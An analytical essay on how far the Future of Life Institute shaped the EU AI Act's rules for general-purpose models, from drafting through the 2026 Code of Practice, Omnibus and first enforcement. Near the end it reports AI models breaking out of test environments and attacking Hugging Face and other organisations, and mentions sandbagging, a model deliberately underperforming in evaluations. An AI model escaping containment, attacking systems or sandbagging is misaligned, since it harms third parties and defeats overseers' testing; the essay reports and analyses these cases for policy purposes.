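| Access for vetted researchers | Rejected | 91, 92 | Access for the Commission and experts it appoints |
| Whistleblower protection | Adopted | 87 | The EU's whistleblower law applies to breaches of the Act |

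### One definition, two classes

FLI's request for a single class is the hardest to judge, because the final Act dropped the separate category of foundation models, as Brakel and Uuk had asked, but then divided general-purpose models into two classes by a different criterion.

A line based on capability largely avoids the incentives FLI feared, though Annex XIII retains some of the problem. If a model is just below the computation threshold and has 9,900 business users in the EU, its developer has a reason to turn away the next hundred, because reaching 10,000 would make it easier for the Commission to move the model into the upper tier. The distortion is probably small, since the Commission doesn't have to move the model and few companies would give up paying customers to avoid the risk.

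More importantly, the Act met FLI's underlying concern through a structure FLI had opposed. In a July 2023 paper, FLI warned about systems that could help people develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons, had unpredicted abilities, or could plan over long periods. Article 55 requires testing (including simulated attacks), incident reporting and security, which are sensible responses to such dangers. But FLI had wanted strong duties for every general-purpose system, and had usually justified them by citing harms that weaker models also cause.

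GPT-3, whose bias against Muslims was FLI's favourite example, would have been in the lower tier, where developers don't have to test for bias. Even the developer of a much larger model might not have to deal with the same fault. Gstrein and colleagues assume it would, and give bias and discrimination as examples of the risks that Article 55 covers. The definition of systemic risk supports them by including effects on fundamental rights that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which is close to FLI's argument that one flaw could reach hundreds of products. However, the definition also limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of a model. A developer could argue that the bias isn't specific to the most advanced models, because GPT-3 had it with a small fraction of the computation.

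The Commission could have put a model like GPT-3 in the upper tier because of its many business users. That would have been legally awkward, since the tier is meant for risks that come from advanced capabilities, and GPT-3's main problem would have been the wide use of a mediocre model.

The standard for the upper tier is also relative, which fits FLI's concern less well than it first appears. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission describes systemic risk as coming from the state of the art "at any given point in time". A model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models appear. If its developer could then argue that the model was no longer among the most advanced, the law would release the developer from the duties for a reason unrelated to safety. The fixed figure of 10^25 limits this problem by keeping the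 presumption in place, unless the Commission raises the figure to keep up with the industry.

### Accuracy, misuse and the disclaimer

In 2022 FLI put Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, ahead of the other high-risk requirements. Of Article 15's three subjects, the final Act requires only cybersecurity from developers of general-purpose models, and only for models in the upper tier. The recruitment firm must still comply with all of Article 15 for its CV-ranking tool, even though the developer of the underlying model doesn't have to reach any level of accuracy.

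The Act uses FLI's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but defines it as use that departs from a system's intended purpose. FLI had started its campaign because GPT-3 had no intended purpose, so the definition is of little use for the models FLI had in mind. Article 55 comes closer to covering such misuse by making developers in the upper tier assess systemic risks that may come from the use of a model. A developer would have to consider whether criminals could use its model to attack hospitals' computers, but might not have to consider whether employers would misuse it to reject job applicants unfairly. For high-risk products, the final Article 9 restored a step that the Council had deleted in 2022, under which providers evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, so in the hiring example that duty falls on the recruitment firm.

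FLI had more success opposing the exemption for developers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions. Articles 51 to 56 contain nothing like it, so OpenAI can't avoid its duties as a model developer by telling customers not to use GPT-4 for recruitment. Article 25 contains a weaker form of it, for cases where a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one. The original provider must normally give that company information and help, but not if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A firm that adapted ChatGPT could therefore have less right to help than a firm that built on the model behind it. FLI had wanted the exemption removed for both chatbots and models.

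### Same words, different rules

Other parts of the Act resemble FLI's proposals mainly in their vocabulary. FLI wanted the rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk to mention "society as a whole". The Act instead uses the phrase in its definition of systemic risk, which applies only to the most advanced models. Developers of these models must report serious incidents, but that term covers only death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model that slowly filled an election campaign with false stories would clearly endanger society, but might never cause an incident that its developer had to report.

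FLI's original example of harm to society, given in 2021, was the micro-targeting of voters. The final version of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended to influence elections or the way people vote. This protects against the harm FLI described, but through a list of intended uses, the method FLI had criticised.

The AI Office has the name that Parliament and FLI used, but not the independence that FLI wanted. Article 3 defines it as a function of the Commission, and the Act's references to the office legally mean the Commission. FLI still got much of what it wanted, because general-purpose models now have a single enforcer. Brakel and Uuk had feared that enforcement would be split among the member states. Gstrein and colleagues describe how this happened with data protection, where critics accused the Irish regulator of being too cautious with the American companies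 based in Ireland. But the Act doesn't separate the office from the Commission's other aims, such as making European industry more competitive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, widened the office's powers but kept it in the Commission.

FLI also wanted regulators, developers and civil society groups to hold regular talks about planned models. The Act provides for a "structured dialogue" only between the AI Office and a developer, before the office takes a formal step such as demanding access. Campaign groups do not take part in it, but civil society and industry are both represented in a separate advisory forum.

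Article 92 includes neither the notified body nor the vetted researchers that FLI asked for. Independent experts can test a model under the article only if the Commission appoints them, usually after the model is on sale. A university researcher who suspects a fault cannot use the article to get access. The 2026 amendments made the Commission responsible for assessing some AI systems before they reach the market, but only finished systems that already needed an outside assessment. A general-purpose model still needs no outside assessment, so the amendments do not meet FLI's request for outside certification.

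The Act's published list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk is a more limited version of the public registration that FLI had proposed for all developers. Article 52 requires the European Commission to keep the list up to date while protecting trade secrets, but it doesn't specify what information the list must include about each model.

The Act has no equivalent of the proposed customer checks. Brakel and Uuk had also suggested a milder alternative, under which developers would build their systems to keep logs automatically and customers would report dangerous events to the developers, much as people report software bugs. The Act did not adopt this for general-purpose models either. Developers in the upper tier must track serious incidents, but the chapter doesn't require their customers to report any to them.

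Whistleblower protection is a clearer success, though Article 87 only protects people who report breaches of the Act. An engineer is covered if she reports that her employer skipped the safety tests required for an upper-tier model. The Act doesn't require those tests for lower-tier models, so a warning that one of them is dangerous might not concern a breach.

### The recruitment firm under the final Act

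The firm with the CV-ranking tool remains the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all the requirements, but it gets more help than it would have under the Commission's 2021 draft. If it builds on a closed model, the developer must tell it what the model can and cannot do, and the type and origin of the training data. The developer must also agree in writing on any further help the firm needs to comply. The firm has no certificate from a notified body to rely on, and the final text left out Parliament's ban on unfair contract terms, so the firm still has to negotiate with a much stronger company.

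Article 89 lets downstream companies report a developer's suspected breach to the AI Office, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. This partly answers the warning about redress that FLI had borrowed from the Dutch group ALLAI. A complaint may lead to an investigation or a fine, but it does not compensate the company for any damage, and the company has to explain which rule the developer broke. If the model is biased but the developer is in the lower tier and has kept its paperwork in order, the developer may not have broken any rule.

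## How much of the outcome can be credited to FLI

In its annual report on 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called itself a "crucial contributor" to the AI Act and claimed an "instrumental role" in making sure that the Act dealt adequately with systems such as GPT-3. By its account, FLI sent the Commission its recommendations in August 2021, Slovenia then proposed to exclude general-purpose systems, and in May 2022, after FLI had continued to educate policymakers, France proposed requirements for the systems' developers. FLI's *EU Commission Manifesto* (2024) similarly says that FLI played "a central role" in the deliberations on how the Act treats risks from AI.

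The dates are right, but FLI exaggerated the beginning and end of the story. It described its August 2021 paper as advice on general-purpose AI, although most of the ten recommendations were about other things. It also treated the French provisions as part of a finished law that Parliament had approved in June 2023. Parliament adopted only its negotiating position that month and did not pass the Act until March 2024. That position did not contain the French provisions either, because Parliament had written its own Article 28b for foundation models.

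### Politico's profile

A Politico profile of FLI from November 2022 is the main outside assessment from the time. According to a summary by the Armenian news site NEWS.am, Politico reported that FLI had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the bill over the previous year, and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side of its arguments. Kai Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss, called FLI's three-person Brussels team "rather pragmatic" and said they had "legal and technical expertise", though they were "sometimes a bit too worried about technology".

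Zenner worked on the bill from the beginning, for a centre-right member who often sided with business, so his praise carries some weight. But he was describing how good FLI was at its job, not whether it changed the text.

Calling Google and Microsoft the losers was also premature. By November the Council had already decided to leave the developers' duties to a later implementing act. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two other lobby watchdogs, from France and Germany, reached nearly the opposite verdict, blaming corporate influence for leaving general-purpose AI "largely exempted from the rules". The two verdicts differ mostly because they use different baselines. The companies lost ground compared with the Slovenian exemption of 2021 but won a good deal compared with Parliament's Article 28b, at least for models below the upper tier.

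### The French reversal

The case for crediting FLI is strongest in May 2022, when France proposed duties for developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than six months later, so the chatbot could not have prompted the proposal. FLI had published its draft articles that March. It had argued for a wider assessment of systems like GPT-3 since August 2021, when few people in Brussels were discussing them.

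The order of events is still fairly weak evidence. Slovenia had listed the division of responsibility between developers and their customers as unresolved in November 2021, so France would have had to return to the subject even without lobbying. Some of FLI's activity also came too late to matter much. Its paper on general-purpose AI is dated 1 May, twelve days before the French text, and a presidency needs time to draft a new title and clear it with its own ministries. If FLI influenced France, it probably did so through the March recommendations or in private conversations.

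### Whose words are in the law

A more direct test is to look for FLI's wording in the official texts. The best place to check is the definition of general-purpose AI, because FLI proposed one in March 2022 and another that October. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the French definition in full, and a different one that matches Parliament's.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Slovenian recital, November 2021 | Systems performing "generally applicable functions" |
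| FLI's draft articles, March 2022 | "able to perform generally applicable functions" |
| French presidency, May 2022 | "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions" |
| Open letter by FLI and nine other groups, October 2022 | Tasks "for which they were not intentionally and specifically trained" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed" |
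| Final Act, 2024 | "displays significant generality" |

FLI's March definition closely resembles the French one, down to the examples of pattern detection and question answering, because both derive from the Slovenian recital, which FLI had copied. FLI changed the Slovenian approach by adding systems with "unintended purposes", but France did not adopt that change. It tied the definition to what the provider intends, which is the idea FLI was trying to move away from. The definition therefore does not support the claim that FLI supplied the French text.

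Parliament's definition, by contrast, contains the unusual phrase "not intentionally and specifically", which FLI staff had used eight months earlier in their paper on defining general-purpose AI. Parliament's drafters changed "trained" to "designed" and kept the rest. Both may have taken the phrase from somewhere else, but it is the clearest trace of FLI's language in an official text.

Parliament's use of FLI's wording helped FLI less than it appears to have done, because Parliament put its main new duties on foundation models, which it defined separately. FLI's words therefore described a category with few obligations. The final Act dropped that phrase. Its definition does refer to "a wide range of distinct tasks", which is close to FLI's wording of July 2023, but Parliament had already used "distinctive tasks" in its definition of a foundation model, so the wording may not have come from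 FLI.

### Access to the wrong institution

FLI had good access for a three-person team. Max Tegmark spoke at the Parliament's hearing in March 2022, and FLI trained parliamentary assistants that spring. In September its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, joined a panel on regulating general-purpose AI organised by the Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank.

However, nearly all the access on record was to Parliament, whereas the institution that changed course in May 2022 was the Council. Parliamentary assistants did not help write the French presidency's text. FLI made its claim under the heading "Advising the EU Presidency on the EU AI Act", which suggests that it did talk to the governments holding the presidency, but it did not describe any meetings or say which presidency it had advised.

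The website and newsletter reached further. National officials struggled as much as anyone to follow a bill that changed every few months, and many of them probably used FLI's site. FLI identifies itself there as the site's maintainer, so readers knew whose work it was. Providing a reliable service makes officials more likely to return a phone call. It is less likely to have changed anyone's mind directly, since much of the content was plain news. The newsletter has continued since the negotiations ended, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the Act in November 2026.

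### Other people with the same idea

In March 2022, FLI acknowledged that others had taken similar positions. It wrote that Voss had suggested "a version of this recommendation" on covering general-purpose AI in his first draft opinion for the legal affairs committee, and it cited the Dutch group ALLAI for the argument that small firms could not carry the burden alone.

FLI also wanted the AI Board to monitor general-purpose systems, and credited a version of that idea to the Parliament's industry committee. On this point, Parliament may well have influenced FLI rather than the reverse. In August 2021 FLI wanted the Board to be able to change the Act by itself. Seven months later it asked for the monitoring role that the committee had already suggested.

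Voss is the more important case. If a senior member of the largest group in Parliament was already proposing to cover general-purpose AI, then part of what FLI counts as its success had support from the start. But FLI had published its first paper months before Voss's draft, and his adviser evidently thought well of FLI's work, so Voss could have got the idea from FLI. The citation does not show who had the idea first, because lobbyists like to credit politicians with proposals whoever thought of them.

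ALLAI's part in the outcome is clearer than FLI's. The French presidency justified its text by the need to distribute responsibilities fairly, an argument ALLAI had made before FLI did. ALLAI's president had also made it at the hearing where Tegmark spoke. FLI, unlike ALLAI, supplied draft articles, but France's rules departed from them on several important points. France and FLI shared a general idea that several groups held.

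### France and the Commission

France also had its own reasons. In May 2022 the best-known general-purpose systems came from American companies, and French firms were mostly their customers. Making the developers responsible moved costs from French businesses to American ones. Politico noticed that FLI appealed to European fears of American and Chinese dominance in technology, and the French government was a good audience for that appeal. Cédric O, then the digital minister, had said that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept different rules from the United States (quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024).

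Eighteen months later O was lobbying for Mistral, and France was leading the effort to remove the developers' duties from the law. National interest explains both of France's positions quite well, while concern about the models' safety explains only the first. A government that had worried about GPT-3 should have worried more about GPT-4, which was more capable.

FLI could still have mattered. A government may not know which rule serves its companies, particularly when big technology firms are telling it that regulating developers will hurt everybody. Someone had to argue that the Slovenian exemption would leave European customers with the costs. FLI, ALLAI and Lilian Edwards all made that argument in the months before France acted, and the small firms' association made it again that autumn.

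The Commission's change of mind about covering general-purpose AI is harder to explain, because Schyns reports it without giving the reason. If the Commission changed its position first, it may have encouraged France to follow, and FLI's submissions to the Commission become more relevant to how much credit FLI deserves. If France changed first, the Commission may simply have accepted a compromise that kept the law tied to high-risk uses.

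### After ChatGPT

FLI deserves less of the credit for what happened from December 2022 on, because by then so many other people had become interested in general-purpose AI, including rapporteurs who had not planned to do much about it.

Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's main drafter of the 2021 proposal, told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025 that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios". With elections due in 2024, he said, "everyone was keen to pass a law fast". *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, the Silicon Continent post from which these quotes are taken, includes FLI's pause letter in that mood, along with Ursula von der Leyen's September 2023 warning about human extinction. Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, also took the interview to mean that many people in the EU had panicked.

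Mazzini now doubts that the EU should regulate AI as a technology, so he had no wish to flatter FLI. If he is right, FLI may have affected the law in 2023 more by alarming people than by careful legal drafting. But the Parliament's negotiators had begun work on general-purpose AI before the pause letter appeared.

His account also explains the form of the final rules better than it explains why they exist. Negotiators hurriedly put together a separate chapter for general-purpose models in 2023, and it sits awkwardly beside the rest of the Act. But the member states had already agreed before ChatGPT came out that developers of these models should have duties.

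The main reason for caution about FLI's claim is that, even if it did persuade France to drop the Slovenian exemption in 2022, this may have changed the drafts more than the law. Had France kept the exemption, Parliament would probably still have written rules for foundation models in 2023, because ChatGPT was already out and Parliament took little from the Council's articles. The final Act might then have looked much as it does now. The French reversal did leave the Council with a position that accepted duties for developers, which FLI could cite against France, Germany and Italy when they tried to remove those duties in November 2023. By then, however, Parliament was refusing to give way, the Commission was offering a compromise, and researchers, small firms and the creative industries were campaigning too.

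FLI deserves even less credit for the two tiers of models in the final rules. It had not asked for tiers, and other groups had proposed them.

### What officials remember

Few accounts exist from the people who negotiated in the Council. For a master's thesis at a Lisbon university, *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, Padeiro (2024) interviewed seven national representatives about lobbying by Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. One called the decision to postpone the rules on general-purpose AI a direct result of the companies' lobbying. Others said the companies had won a delay but not everything they wanted.

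The interviews help explain how lobbying worked. All seven officials said that position papers mattered, partly because governments lacked the technical knowledge to judge the bill. Two of them called the papers lobbying "disguised as information" but still found some of the proposals helpful. Two others complained that there were far too many papers and that many repeated each other. Google annoyed several officials, one of whom described repeated calls to a private phone.

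A small group with technical staff and a ready-made legal text could do well in such a setting. Two of the officials preferred dealing with civil society groups, which they considered better informed than the companies, and two more said such groups had helped shape the Act. However, they were thinking mainly of privacy and ethics, and Padeiro reports their views on civil society as a whole, not on FLI in particular.

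An obvious weakness of the thesis is that Padeiro started by assuming the companies' lobbying had been influential and looked for evidence of how. His internship at Portugal's mission to the EU no doubt helped him get interviews, but he kept the officials anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of them worked for France or the Czech Republic when those countries held the presidency. An official whose government only commented on the French text would not know who had talked to the people who wrote it.

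Other academic work also does not establish how much FLI influenced the Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) examines what companies, campaigners and other non-state actors wanted from the law, but not who got it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) names President Macron, the big technology companies and LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI, as examples of those who influenced the Act. FLI's absence from these examples is slight evidence against its influence, but the list is short and leans towards the public disputes of 2023.

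### The missing records

Governments hold most of the evidence that could settle the question, and many of them have no lobbying register. An EU official told Schyns that diplomats' contacts with lobbyists fell within the "hard core" of national sovereignty and that the EU could not intervene. The French and Czech missions, which chaired the negotiations in 2022, did not respond to her requests for comment.

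Facebook's talks with member states about the Act came to light by accident, because it mentioned them at a meeting with the Commission in October 2021 and someone recorded the remark. No similar record has surfaced for FLI. Corporate Europe Observatory found in earlier research that business lobbies outnumbered trade unions and NGOs in the Council by thirteen to one, and civil society groups told Schyns that Parliament was more receptive to them. This makes it somewhat less likely that a small non-profit changed the French government's position, though FLI was arguing for European business as well as for safety and may have had an easier time than most non-profits.

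The public record of lobbying in Parliament is missing FLI's undeclared meetings with members' assistants. Comparing an attendance list from FLI's workshop with the amendments that members filed a few weeks later would provide better evidence than anything now public. For the Council, the useful documents would be FLI's emails to the French mission between January and May 2022. FLI could publish its side of that correspondence if it wanted to prove its claim.

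FLI probably helped to bring about the French reversal, as one of several groups making the same argument to a government that had reasons to listen. Its influence is visible in Parliament's definition but faint in the final text. It is fair to call FLI "instrumental" if the word means useful, but there is no good evidence that the rules would not exist without FLI, and the events of 2023 count against that stronger claim.

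### The effective altruism objection

Politico also reported two worries about FLI itself, one of which was its best-known donor, Elon Musk. He had just bought Twitter and was dismissing much of its staff as regulators watched. Politico thought this might make lawmakers nervous about talking to FLI. Any nervousness was short-lived. Five months later the Parliament's negotiators publicly welcomed part of a letter that Musk had signed.

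The other worry was FLI's ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them think preventing human extinction, including from AI, should be a top priority. CEPS (2024), the Brussels think tank, describes the related philosophy of longtermism as making the long-term future "the absolute priority" for policymakers, and considers it flawed. Critics feared that a group with such views would draw attention away from people whom AI was already harming.

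In the profile, Mark Brakel answered that the two kinds of harm were connected. He mentioned plane crashes in which the autopilot could not be overruled, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on an algorithm trained to maximise engagement. "These are AI safety failures today," he said, and more powerful systems might make them worse. The examples are rather loose, since the attack on the Capitol had much more behind it than an algorithm. But they were typical of how FLI argued in Brussels, where it seldom asked anyone to accept a claim about extinction.

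CEPS noted with relief that the AI Act does not mention extinction. Some of FLI's critics wanted much the same rules as FLI. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decision-making, objects to the attention given to superintelligence but thinks that highly capable models "already demand urgent governance". In March 2022, FLI had cited the group as an ally on transparency.

The objection is stronger against the final Act than against FLI's proposals. The Act places its safety duties on the most powerful models and mainly requires documentation for the rest, which suits people worried about catastrophe better than people worried about biased hiring. FLI had asked for strong duties on both groups of models, and the companies and governments that wanted lighter rules did at least as much as FLI to bring about the two-tier system.

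The debate has since moved to the people who enforce the law. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophe was gaining influence there. The links are not surprising, because the unit has to assess systemic risks and a large share of the people who had studied them before 2024 came from the movement or were funded by it. They could still affect which dangers the office investigates first, whatever FLI achieved while the law was being written.

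## The rules in force, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act left the Commission and the companies to settle much of its detail later, and their decisions could still reverse the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) 2023 losses or its gains. Its biggest loss was over outside testing. FLI had wanted a notified body to inspect developers and independent auditors to test their models, but the Act let developers do their own testing.

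### The Code of Practice

The AI Office began organising a code of practice for general-purpose AI in September 2024. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, who had spoken out in 2023 against exempting foundation models. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). After three drafts, the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began to apply.

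The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers, and one on safety and security for developers of models with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework for managing risk. For each model, it has to consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It tests the model for each danger, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards or withhold the model. It also sends the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for going ahead.

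This chapter restored outside testing by requiring signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip this if its model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories also have to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after release, which is similar to the access for vetted researchers that FLI had failed to get into the Act.

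This is still much less than FLI wanted. A notified body could have kept a model off the market by refusing to certify it, but under the code the developer chooses the evaluator, receives its report and makes the final decision. Many groups had called for outside testing since 2023, so its return is weak evidence of FLI's own influence.

The code moved away from FLI's original argument on discrimination. An earlier draft had listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the main systemic risks. The final version leaves developers to determine whether their models pose this risk or other risks to fundamental rights and society. Bias against Muslims like GPT-3's, which was FLI's main example in 2021, would not be on the compulsory list even in an upper-tier model.

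Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German lobby watchdog, concluded in 2025 that the companies had weakened the code. They objected that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while campaign groups had far fewer chances to be heard. The companies thought the code was too strict. Meta complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act, and Google warned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe.

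Both complaints can be true, since companies can win concessions and still dislike what is left. The watchdogs had better evidence of unequal access than of its effects, and they published before the final version came out. The change on discrimination is consistent with their account, but also with the priorities of drafters such as Bengio, who worried most about catastrophic risks.

Google signed anyway, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose interests France and Germany had defended in November 2023, also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign.

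### What the Omnibus postponed

In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Risto Uuk of FLI argued against a delay in an article with Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the Act as an assistant to Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's rapporteurs.

The delay came but did not affect general-purpose models. As scheduled, their developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

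The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that amended the Act, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU. The rules for uses such as recruitment will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

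The Commission's 2021 draft would have put duties on the small firm with the CV-ranking tool but not on OpenAI, and the Omnibus temporarily reversed this. Until December 2027, OpenAI has duties under the Act for its models, while the firm does not have to meet the high-risk requirements. FLI had wanted duties on both. A rejected applicant gains little from this, because OpenAI's paperwork does not show whether the firm's rankings are fair.

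The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the central enforcer that FLI had asked for. IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments, describes the proposal as giving the office centralised oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists new enforcement powers for the office among the changes in the final text.

### Who is above the threshold

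In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a numerical test for general-purpose models. According to PPC Land, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or images. GPT-3's training is usually estimated at 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, about three times the threshold, so a model like it would be covered.

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes take more than a third of the original training computation. For GPT-3, that threshold would be about 10^23 FLOP. If the recruitment firm fine-tuned GPT-3 on 5,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, at six operations per parameter and token for 175 billion parameters. That is about one 20,000th of the threshold, so the firm would not normally become the provider of a new model.

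The upper tier's threshold, 10^25, faces more serious problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had found more than 30 models above it by June 2025. The group reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware and, for less-known laboratories, looked for models whose test scores matched those of models known to be above the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so, and 10^25 was still in the law in July.

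Better training methods cause the opposite problem. As Google had pointed out in 2023, a very capable model may need less computation than the threshold assumes. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026, close to what OpenAI used for GPT-3. At that rate, which is only an illustration, a dangerous model could end up far below the threshold.

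The Commission therefore has reasons to move the threshold in both directions. Raising it would keep the upper tier for the most advanced models, and Epoch AI has warned that regulators using a fixed threshold must either raise it over time or cope with a large number of models. Lowering it would cover efficient models that can do what only the largest could do before. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists "algorithmic improvements" as a possible reason, according to the copy on ai-act-law.eu. Given FLI's concern with extreme risks, it would make more sense to test what models can do and use computation only to decide which ones to test first. Once the Commission has found a capable model below the threshold, it can already place that model in the upper tier.

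### FLI's seven requests

After the Act passed, FLI turned to the rules for enforcing it. In November 2024 it commented on the plans for the scientific panel, which can formally warn the AI Office. The panel's chair is now Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks. Its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, comes from The Future Society, which signed FLI's open letter in 2022. People with concerns like FLI's now have a formal way to prompt an investigation, although there is no evidence that FLI's comments helped get them appointed.

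FLI's most detailed work came in April 2026, in response to the Commission's draft regulation on how it would evaluate models and run cases that might end in a fine. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supported much of the draft, especially the Commission's right to inspect a model's weights (its trained parameters) and to have the same access as the developer's own staff. Testers who can only send a model questions may miss a lot. When METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3, it warned that its set-up could not rule out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

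The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, kept staff-level access. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had objected that this standard would vary from one developer to another. The regulation also kept the Commission's power to make a developer switch off any logging of the evaluation. FLI had welcomed this power because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt its model to them. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

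FLI did less well with its requests for changes.

| FLI's request | The final regulation |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules for outside experts | Partly adopted: experts must declare their interests, and the Commission may dismiss them |
| Interim measures at any stage, explicitly including models already on sale | Not adopted: only before proceedings open |
| Confidentiality for companies that complain | No explicit rule |
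| Rules for periodic penalty payments | Not adopted: the payments are mentioned, without grounds or amounts |
| Published findings and a role for civil society | Not adopted |
| Evaluation periods suited to the model's complexity | Not adopted: left to the Commission |
| Access to models without their safeguards | Not named, but probably covered |

Uuk had wanted experts to have no current ties to developers, but he proposed letting people come straight from industry until August 2028 because so few others knew how to test these models. After that, a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months would have disqualified a candidate. He also asked for a 12-month ban on experts joining a developer after their evaluation work, so that they would not be lenient toward a future employer. The Commission did not include the ban, and it only has to consider past contracts.

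The missing rule on complaints matters most to firms like the one with the CV-ranking tool. If that firm reports OpenAI to the AI Office and OpenAI finds out, the firm could lose access to the model its product depends on. The final regulation protects "confidential information" in general, which might cover the firm's name, but relying on that would be risky for a small company.

Some of the other losses are less serious. The Commission can allow plenty of time for an evaluation without a rule requiring it. Employees can normally use versions of a model without its safeguards, so staff-level access should include those versions. The request on periodic penalties, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply, may have been impossible to grant. The Commission was writing rules of procedure, and it probably could not have used them to set penalties when the Act does not specify the grounds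 or amounts.

Developers got at least one concession. The final text gives them at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft.

### The first cases

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, which Euronews wrote made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator" (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit with the new powers had 36 staff.

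The office already had a difficult case. In July OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

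On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers in the upper tier. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes this as the end of a "very cooperative" period in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

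By 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough, and quotes Virkkunen as saying that the office's requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". In 2023 FLI had asked for both external evaluation and checks on customers' use, but the Act had required neither. The regulator's questions are much weaker than a legal duty, but they now give a developer without good answers a reason to worry.

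Uuk reported in FLI's newsletter that in November the Commission asked for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The same issue covered an open letter in which The Future Society and two other groups urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. The groups also wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, such as how much computation they used for training, because the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

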